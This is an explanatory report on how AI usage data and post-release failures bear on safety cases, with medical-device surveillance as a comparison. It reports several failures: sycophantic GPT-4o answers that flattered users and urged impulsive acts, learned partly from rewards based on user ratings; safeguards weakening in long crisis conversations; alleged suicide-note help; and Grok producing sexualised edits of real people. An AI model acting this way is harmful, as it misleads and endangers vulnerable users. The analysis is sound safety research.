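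Some uses are tied to dates. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and on 16 April they dropped sharply. May is a quiet month for American taxes, so the ratio to an average day over the whole year might be smaller. Even so, a developer that tested a model in February and released it in April would have seen a very different mix of questions after release than in testing, though the date of this shift is known in advance.

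Researchers outside the companies can now observe some of these patterns. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of Americans. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. Questions about schoolwork climbed in late August and fell by half over the winter break, which supports Anthropic's explanation for the drop in coursework.

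Health was the largest of the panel's 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations, and its share peaked at about one in eight around 5 and 6 a.m. Medical use of a real assistant is therefore not far from that of the invented one, where it grew from 2% to 15% of traffic.

A common unwritten assumption in safety cases is that users will check what they read. In the panel's conversations about politics, users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of cases and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Some may have checked an answer elsewhere without mentioning it, and people may be more careful about medicine than about politics. But a safety case that relies on users to catch errors needs better evidence that they do.

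### How many people ask for advice

Estimates of how often people use assistants for a given purpose can differ widely. On 29 November 2026, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times article "A.I. Is His Wingman" on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared. According to Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, the document put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. In April, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) had put personal guidance at about 6% for Claude. Published figures for other similar-sounding categories are also quite different.

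| Estimate | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Users ask what they themselves should do in their personal lives | about 6% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Guidance is the main thing the conversation produces | 11% |
| OpenAI document, as reported by Faisal | Life advice | about 15% |
| ChatGPT study, as reported by *What ChatGPT Users Want* | Guidance of any practical kind | 28.3% |
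| OpenAI, on the same study | "Asking" rather than "doing" or "expressing" | 49% |

Anthropic's April definition excludes requests for objective information and for opinions in general terms. The question "Should I take this with my blood-pressure tablets?" counts, but asking whether the two drugs interact probably doesn't, although a wrong answer to either question could harm the user. The developer would need to count both questions to support a claim about wrong drug advice, but the narrower category may be better for a claim about flattering answers.

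The 6% is also an unusual measure because it counts each user once. Anthropic started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found some 38,000 requests for guidance among those. Someone who held 200 conversations about code therefore counts no more than someone who asked once about a divorce. This is sensible for describing users, but the weighted sum requires shares of traffic.

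Different definitions probably explain only part of the difference. Nearly half of the advice in the OpenAI document concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, or about 7% of all ChatGPT conversations. Relationships made up 12% of Anthropic's 6%, or about 0.7% of conversations. OpenAI's category is broader, but a tenfold gap suggests the two products also attract different uses, so one assistant's share is a poor guide to another's.

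The Rutgers team measured health use in two ways on the same panel, so the difference between the results shows the effect of definitions. Conversations mainly about health and medicine made up 10.2%, but the share was 22% when a classifier looked for health in every conversation and included emotional support.

If a developer multiplies each share by the 250 failures per million conversations assumed earlier for health, the narrow definition adds about 26 failures per million to the total and the broad one adds about 55. Either figure could be wrong, because the failure rate for emotional support may be quite different from the rate for questions about symptoms. The developer has to use the same definition to measure both the share and the failure rate.

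Some of the uses in the Times article would be hard to guess from any of these categories. A Manhattan hedge fund employee uploads transcripts of his dates to Claude for analysis. A psychotherapist in Portugal uploads transcripts of her client sessions to ChatGPT to review her own work. Both might count as advice or document analysis, but a test of either category would probably not include anything like them.

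### From finding a use to testing for it

Anthropic then examined how Claude answered the requests for guidance. Of these requests, 27% were about health and wellness and 26% about careers, followed by relationships and personal finance. People asked about medicine doses, infant care and credit-card debt. Some said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

The researchers concentrated on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. This fault had led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Claude might, for instance, agree that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

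One study found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked an assistant for advice, but the rate was 25% for advice about relationships and 38% for advice about spirituality. A developer who had tested advice in general might have seen a figure near 9% and missed the higher rates on these two topics.

Anthropic decided to work on relationship guidance because it produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up only 12% of requests for guidance, but 25% of those conversations were sycophantic. That amounts to 3 sycophantic conversations per 100 requests for guidance, a third of the total. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy but far fewer requests. Anthropic needed usage data to make this choice on the basis of numbers.

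The researchers then looked for causes. Users pushed back against Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with such pushback and 9% of those without it.

However, the more frequent pushback explains little of the difference between topics. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, six extra cases per hundred conversations, each with a nine-point higher risk, would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point, but the actual rate was 16 points above the average. Pushback may have a stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or the one-sided account may be enough by itself to raise the rate. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the two act together.

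Anthropic used the patterns it found to create invented conversations for training. In some, users criticised Claude's first assessment, and in others they gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

The researchers tested Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This is harder than starting a new conversation, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. The method resembles OpenAI's replays, but it deliberately selects past failures, as the Challenging Prompts set does.

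Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved across guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

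Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things change between models. The halving also comes from a test of difficult cases, so it doesn't give the rate in ordinary use. To find that rate, a developer would have to repeat the original measurement on conversations with the new model.

People were already asking Claude about their relationships when Anthropic measured the problem, so the evidence came too late for the original release. The new test protects only the users of later models, but the next safety case can use a measured rate instead of an assumption.

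### When users like what may harm them

An Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 looked for disempowerment, meaning exchanges in which people risk giving up their own judgement to the assistant. For example, Claude might write the full text of a personal message that depends on the user's own values. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam et al., 2026) highlights the study's finding that users can rate such exchanges higher than others. Developers often treat users' ratings as a sign that an answer was good, but a developer who relied on them as evidence of safety could overlook these exchanges.

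Cheng and colleagues studied the related habit of asking an AI to judge a situation or make a decision instead of asking for help thinking it through. Fifty-two people donated chat histories containing 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among questions on personal, subjective matters, the share in which users asked the AI to judge, decide or write for them rose steadily.

A safety case that listed only topics and their shares of use would not show when people come to rely much more on an assistant's answers. For example, a person can ask about the same job for three years, first requesting a list of considerations and later simply asking whether to resign.

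Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role in which they used AI most often, and donors generally underestimated how often they let AI decide. Surveys are therefore a weak substitute for records of use. The sample is small and unusual, though. The researchers chose people who already used AI for personal questions, and only 52 of the 139 who qualified completed the study.

### Agents that work for longer with fewer approvals

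Agents provide the clearest evidence that use can change without a corresponding change in the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code and the actions of agents that customers build through the API. The researchers measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the longest turns grew rapidly. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer who tracked only the median would have missed this increase.

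Anthropic released new models during this period. If their abilities had been the main cause of the increase, the longest turns should have jumped in length at each release. They lengthened smoothly instead, so the researchers suggest that experienced users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. Daily improvements to the product around the model could also have produced a smooth rise. The figures therefore show that something besides new models contributed, but they can't separate the users' effect from the product's. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

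Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking more often than new users do. By default, it asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experience may not explain the whole difference, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start.

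Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 of an agent's proposed actions is harmful, and that a user who reviews every action stops nine in ten of the harmful ones. If 20% of actions are approved automatically, 0.28 harmful actions per 10,000 get through. If 40% are, 0.46 get through, almost two thirds more, even though the model is the same. A trial before release would recruit mostly beginners, and so would give roughly the lower figure.

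This calculation leaves out supervision by interruption. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, and newer users in 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Interruptions can limit the damage from a long series of mistakes, but they can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

Anthropic therefore also looked at what agents do. In a sample of 998,481 actions through the API, Claude classified 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% as having a person involved in some way. The researchers checked its labels and found that it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when there was none, so the true level of supervision may be lower.

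Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Agents were only beginning to spread to medicine, finance and customer service. If their use there grows, the proportion of irreversible actions may rise, and programmers' habits may not carry over to people who can't easily check the results.

If a safety case assumes that a person approves each action, that assumption can gradually become false as individual users turn on automatic approval. The developer can track this easily because its own product records which sessions use automatic approval. Before release, it can also test the model with and without automatic approval and calculate how much automatic approval there could be before the safety case no longer held.

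### What usage data leave out

Each company sees only its own traffic. The ChatGPT study covers consumer plans, and the published results from Clio exclude business customers and organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. OpenAI's replays left out much the same kinds of use, so usage analytics can't show what the replays missed. The Rutgers panel is independent of OpenAI, but it contains only people who agreed to share their conversations, and people who use an assistant for something embarrassing or illegal have good reason not to join.

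Products that other firms build through an API are even harder to observe. Anthropic could examine individual actions by its customers' agents but had no reliable way to connect them into whole tasks. An agent might read a patient's record in one request and send a message in the next, and the company would not know that the two belonged together. It also couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed the results later. Its published analysis excluded groups of actions that came from too few customers, so it would at first omit a new use by a single hospital or bank.

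AI models assign nearly all the labels, and privacy rules often prevent people from checking them. Even an accurate classifier can badly misjudge how common a rare use is. Suppose a use makes up 0.1% of conversations, and the classifier recognises 90% of these but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The measured share will be about 0.59%, nearly six times the true figure, and about 85% of the flagged conversations will be false positives. People also disagree about subtler categories. In Cheng and colleagues' study, two expert annotators agreed with each other only about as well as each agreed with the model.

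Transcripts also don't show what users do after the conversation, such as whether they took the tablets, resigned or sent the message. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of users mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Earlier trials found that most people report following an AI's advice, so the outcome that a safety case is about often happens after the conversation.

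When people download a model and run it on their own or rented computers, the developer doesn't receive their conversations and so has no usage data. Some people choose such a model for this reason, so usage figures from Claude or ChatGPT are a poor basis for estimating what those people do with it.

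## Failures that came to light after release

Developers learn of some changes in use only when something goes wrong. A failure can show which usage assumption was false, provided that someone works out what use the developer expected, whether a test could have caught the problem, who noticed it and how long that took. If nobody had foreseen the use, the developer needs a better way of noticing what people do with its product. Otherwise, the developer may only have needed to run a test or act on the result.

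### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users far too readily. It flattered them and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check.

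| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test, a trial of the new version on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

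None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI knew about the risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but OpenAI did not yet use their work in release decisions.

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, though they didn't name sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

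The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also depended partly on what users liked. Both reward a model for telling people what they want to hear, so a model that learned to do this in training was likely to pass the test.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account adds that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

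Users were complaining about the tone of a ChatGPT update before OpenAI withdrew it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI responded quickly, but some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many were exposed to the update in those few days.

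OpenAI also said that users were seeking very personal advice from ChatGPT more often than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The failure rate r(u) for advice therefore rose when its share of traffic p(u) had also been growing, and the two effects multiply. With invented figures, suppose that advice grows from 5% to 10% of conversations while the share of those conversations with a sycophantic answer rises from 5% to 20%. Sycophantic advice then rises from 0.25% to 2% of all conversations, an eightfold increase. A developer who still assumed the old share of advice would expect only a fourfold increase.

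Graders could have found the problem with a fairly simple test of whether the model kept its position when a user objected. Anthropic later ran this kind of test for personal guidance. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behavioural faults, including problems with deception and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a release. It also committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing, even when A/B results look good.

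### Emotional crises and long conversations

OpenAI had foreseen that people in distress would talk to ChatGPT. Since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with empathy, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). But it learned over time that these safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. The filters that block harmful replies also let some through, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

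The developer of the invented assistant in the claim tree tested only conversations of up to 30 messages, so it would have missed this. Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If a model gave a harmful reply to 1% of messages from a person in crisis, and the failures were independent, someone who sent 400 such messages would have a 98% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

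In October 2025, the company estimated how many people such conversations involve. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

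The categories overlap, and the message figure for suicide uses a broader definition than the user figure. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent.

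These estimates are uncertain because the conversations are so rare. For psychosis and mania, wrongly flagging one ordinary message in 10,000 would roughly double the measured share of messages. OpenAI accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its figures may change considerably as its methods improve. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people who were already unwell will have turned to it.

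Because these messages are rare, a random sample of traffic is also a poor test of how safely a model handles them. A sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 50 with signs of suicidal thinking. If the model answered all 50 well, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 6% by the rule of three. The sample would contain about 10 messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and if the model answered all of those well, the bound would be about 26%. A developer therefore has to seek out such conversations.

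OpenAI tests its models on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. On the set for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the updated GPT-5 model gave an acceptable answer in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the August version. The scores rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Because OpenAI chose conversations likely to cause failures, these scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

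Clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health. The automated score implies a larger improvement, 89% fewer failures than the August version of GPT-5, but the two figures need not agree because they compare the new model with different older models. The clinicians also disagreed with one another in about a quarter of cases, which limits how precisely anyone can define a good answer.

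OpenAI estimated that the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real traffic had fallen by 65% in conversations about mental health emergencies and about suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It gave these reductions without the underlying rates, so outsiders can't calculate from them how many people still receive a bad answer.

OpenAI's standard pre-release tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, but the company did not announce until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. It also built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on them. In February 2026 it described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then announced updates to help the model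 detect risks that emerge gradually.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that he began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for homework and other everyday tasks, then started confiding in it about his mental health. By December he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information, helped him write a suicide note and discouraged him from telling them about an earlier attempt.

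If the account is accurate, his use of the product changed in purpose and length over a few months. A developer that classified users by their first requests would have classified him as a student who wanted help with schoolwork.

The lawsuit also concerns what OpenAI knew at the time. Arshad reports that the company's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content. The parents complain that OpenAI still let the conversations continue. They call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and deny that it was an unforeseen edge case. If they are right, the monitoring worked, but the company had not set up an adequate response to the flags.

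OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. Booth (2025), in *USA*, quotes the company's court filing, which attributes the harm to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The filing adds that the terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company has given the court the transcripts.

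Terms of use can narrow what a developer permits, but they are weak evidence of what people will do. OpenAI had been training its models for two years to handle conversations about self-harm, so it had plainly foreseen such conversations in general. Its lawyers may mean something narrower by "unforeseeable", such as the particular way Adam used the product, and the court will apply a legal test rather than an engineering one.

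The Raine case is still pending. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. The lawsuits all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs. In August the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

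More lawsuits followed on 14 October, when eight state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege harms including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. Four more people or families sued in San Francisco the same day, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

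### Grok's image editing

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted many of the results as public replies.

Anyone designing an image editor for a social network in late 2025 had good reason to expect this misuse. An app called DeepNude caused an outcry in 2019 by turning photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and many imitations followed. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

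A tester could have checked for the problem before release with one photograph and one plainly worded request. The link to a social network made the misuse easier, since users no longer had to find a special app and could pick a photograph from the same site where they would publish the result. A safety case for the image model alone would have missed much of this risk, because it came from xAI's decision to link the model to a social network.

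Women whose pictures users had altered were among the first to object publicly. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which meant fewer people could misuse it but did not prevent the misuse. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then regulators in several countries were investigating. The developer needed a working restriction more than further information about how people might use the tool.

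### An influence campaign found by monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to a Russian influence campaign. The Record (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

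Developers have long expected propagandists to use their models, and a red team can test whether a model will help an obvious propagandist. A request for a memo in the style of a ministry is harder to judge, because a novelist or a teacher might make it too. Much of the deception depended on the research centre and on how the operators presented the documents, and no test of the model's answers could reveal either. An investigator who can see many requests from connected accounts has a better chance of recognising a campaign.

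Monitoring detected this campaign only after some of its claims had spread. The number of campaigns a developer has banned is a poor measure of how many exist, since it depends on how hard the developer looks and how well the operators hide. A safety case can cite the bans as evidence that monitoring sometimes works. To claim that it usually works, the developer would need something like a trial in which investigators try to find invented campaigns run by a red team.

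### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo decides where its driverless taxis can go, so its safety argument can specify the cities, types of road and conditions in which a car may drive. A chat assistant, by contrast, receives whatever its users type. Several Waymo cars still entered a freeway that was closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways.

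Waymo says nobody was hurt and no collisions resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of November, the company had issued two recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…*. The freeway incidents are consistent with this good overall record, because an average over all driving can hide poor performance in a rare situation.

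Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's cars encounter a closed road once every 100,000 miles and respond wrongly 1% of the time. In 270 million miles they would encounter 2,700 closures and mishandle 27. If none of the mistakes caused an injury, the crash rate would not change. The company would have to count mishandled closures separately to find the weakness.

Engineers can stage familiar roadworks on a test track, but they can't stage every arrangement of cones, signs and police cars. Surprises can therefore still happen within a precise boundary on where a system operates, though the boundary makes them easier to respond to. Waymo could stop freeway rides and keep the rest of its service, while a chat developer that wanted to withdraw medical advice would first have to recognise every medical question.

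### What incident collections can show

Researchers collect such failures in public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and groups those about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news stories and sorts them largely automatically.

One well-documented incident can refute a claim that something will never happen. An incident may also suggest what to test, such as longer conversations or a particular combination of tools. If similar failures appear in several companies' products, a developer should check its own products even if nobody has complained.

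The collections can't show how often a harm occurs. The number of entries depends on three quantities:

entries = uses × harm per use × share of harms that somebody reports

Suppose one assistant has a billion uses and causes harm once in ten million uses, and people report half the cases. It will have 50 entries. A second assistant has 100 million uses and causes harm once in a million, but people report only a tenth of the cases, so it will have 10. The first has five times as many entries, although it causes harm a tenth as often per use. Neither collection can supply the total number of uses, and nobody knows what share of harms people report.

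The press influences that share. A death or a lawsuit against a famous company is likely to make the news and may lead to many stories. A person who took too much of a medicine on an assistant's advice and recovered at home will probably never appear. Someone who doesn't realise the advice was wrong can't report it.

The cause of an incident is often unclear as well. The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI's statement about the Raine lawsuit under a heading in which the teenager "allegedly" received harmful guidance. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in the OECD monitor about a British 16-year-old, is worded less carefully. Its AI-written summary presents it as fact that the failure of ChatGPT's safeguards directly contributed to his death. A notice on the page states that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

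Individual stories can't show whether a very widely used product causes harm. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. Among 900 million people, that rate would mean about 81,000 deaths a year even if none of them had ever used a chatbot. If an assistant raised the risk by 1%, there would be about 810 more deaths a year, and it would be hard to tell from news stories which ones they were. A 1% reduction would prevent about 810 deaths, none of which would appear in a collection of incidents. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing similar people who do and do not use the assistant.

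*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) called for regulators to learn who uses AI models, how they use them and what harm results. It noted that companies reported incidents only through voluntary programmes. Developers have since published more about use, and some laws now require them to report serious incidents. But a regulator can calculate a rate of harm only if its figures for use and harm cover the same product and period.

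### How much was really unforeseen

Almost any failure looks predictable afterwards, so a failure counts as foreseen here only if somebody had identified the use or the danger in a document, a training method or a law before the release in question. Most of the failures described here were foreseen in this sense, at least in outline.

Sycophancy is the clearest example of a known danger that a developer did not test for. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it, but no release test measured it. Testers were also uneasy, and the company did not act on that warning. For Grok, the danger was public knowledge and the law had already addressed it. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI detected a danger and failed to respond, though a court has yet to decide whether that is fair.

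Developers seem to have foreseen changes in the amount and duration of use less well. OpenAI knew that people asked ChatGPT for advice, but it did not expect personal advice to become so important so quickly. It had prepared for messages about suicide, but less well for conversations that went on for months. In both cases, developers could have included the right topic in a list of expected uses and still run the wrong tests.

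Conversations that might feed a user's delusions are closer to an unforeseen use. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of someone who believes, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief, because its first safeguards had focused on acute self-harm. But the general risk that a model would agree with false beliefs was already known. Calculator hacking, in which a model used its web browser to do sums, was more surprising, but it was a new failure in ordinary use rather than a new use.

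These cases therefore support better testing for known dangers and firmer rules for acting on warnings more than they support the idea that nobody could have known. But they are a biased sample, because harms that already have names are easier for journalists and lawyers to describe and for databases to categorize. If people used an assistant in a completely new way that harmed them slowly, they might not connect the harm with the assistant, and then it would not appear in any of these collections.

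## How medical devices are watched after approval

AI incident databases depend mostly on news stories and volunteers, but US law requires companies that sell medical devices to report certain failures to the government. This duty is part of postmarket surveillance, the collection and review of safety data on a medical product after it goes on sale. Device makers face much the same problem as AI developers, because they test a product for a stated use and doctors and patients then decide how to use it. Regulators have worked on this problem since 1976, when Congress passed the first modern law on devices.

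### From authorisation to recall

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the US, starts from the intended use. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper written for its advisers on digital health, defines this as the general purpose of the product or its function. The intended use decides whether software counts as a medical device at all. Together with the level of risk, it also decides how the device reaches the market:

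- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The maker has to supply its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.
- **De Novo classification** is for devices of low to moderate risk when nothing similar is on the market.
- **510(k) notification** is for devices of low to moderate risk that resemble one already on sale, called the predicate. The maker has to show that the new device has the same intended use and that any technical differences don't raise new kinds of safety question.

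The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from review. Almost all AI-enabled devices take the 510(k) route, which often requires no clinical trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, 668 of which took this route.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting duties that begin once a device is on sale. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have helped to cause. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Importers and facilities such as hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

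These reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A reportable event can involve a user's error as well as a device fault, so the database can in principle show that people are using a product in ways its maker didn't expect.

The FDA can also require active follow-up. It can make a further study a condition of premarket approval, and it can order surveillance of some devices already on sale, such as those whose failure would probably do serious harm. Such a study follows a known number of patients, so it can measure the rate of problems, which can't be calculated from reports alone.

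The last step is a recall, in which a company corrects or removes a defective device. For software, this may just mean an update or new instructions. Companies begin most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one.

### The European duty to go looking

The EU's Medical Device Regulation relies less on waiting for reports. Every maker must have a surveillance plan that covers how it will collect data on its device and what results would make it reconsider whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The plan must also include clinical follow-up, the continued study of how the device performs in patients, unless the maker justifies leaving it out.

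One stated aim of the follow-up is to find systematic misuse or off-label use, so that the maker can check whether its declared purpose for the device is still correct. Under the rule, assumptions about how the device will be used are therefore something to test after release. The EU AI Act adds separate monitoring duties for high-risk AI systems.

Makers must also publish field safety notices when they take corrective action in Europe. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for notices about 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised. It found 179 separate notices about only 39 of the devices. That number can't show whether the European system works better, because a device with no notices may be safe, badly monitored or not sold in Europe.

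### Off-label use and what the maker knows

Off-label use means using an authorised product for a purpose or a kind of patient that its authorisation does not cover. US law leaves the practice of medicine to doctors, so a surgeon may use a device on a child even if the FDA authorised it only for adults. The maker generally may not promote that use without a new authorisation.

When a doctor uses a product off-label, the patient still has some protection because the doctor has medical training, can examine the patient and may be held liable for the result. Someone who asks a chat assistant how much of a medicine to give a toddler is also using the assistant beyond its stated purpose, but often without any of those safeguards.

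Manufacturers usually learn about off-label use eventually, and for years it was unclear how this knowledge affected them legally. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) quotes the old rule, which required a manufacturer that knew people would use its device for another purpose to supply adequate labelling for that purpose. Manufacturers worried that merely knowing about a use could make them responsible for it.

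The FDA changed the rule in 2021. The current text, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it can all show this intent. Those circumstances include people using the product, with the company's knowledge, for something that its labels and advertisements never mention. However, the FDA will not conclude that a company intends a new use of an authorised device solely because the company knows that health care providers use it that way.

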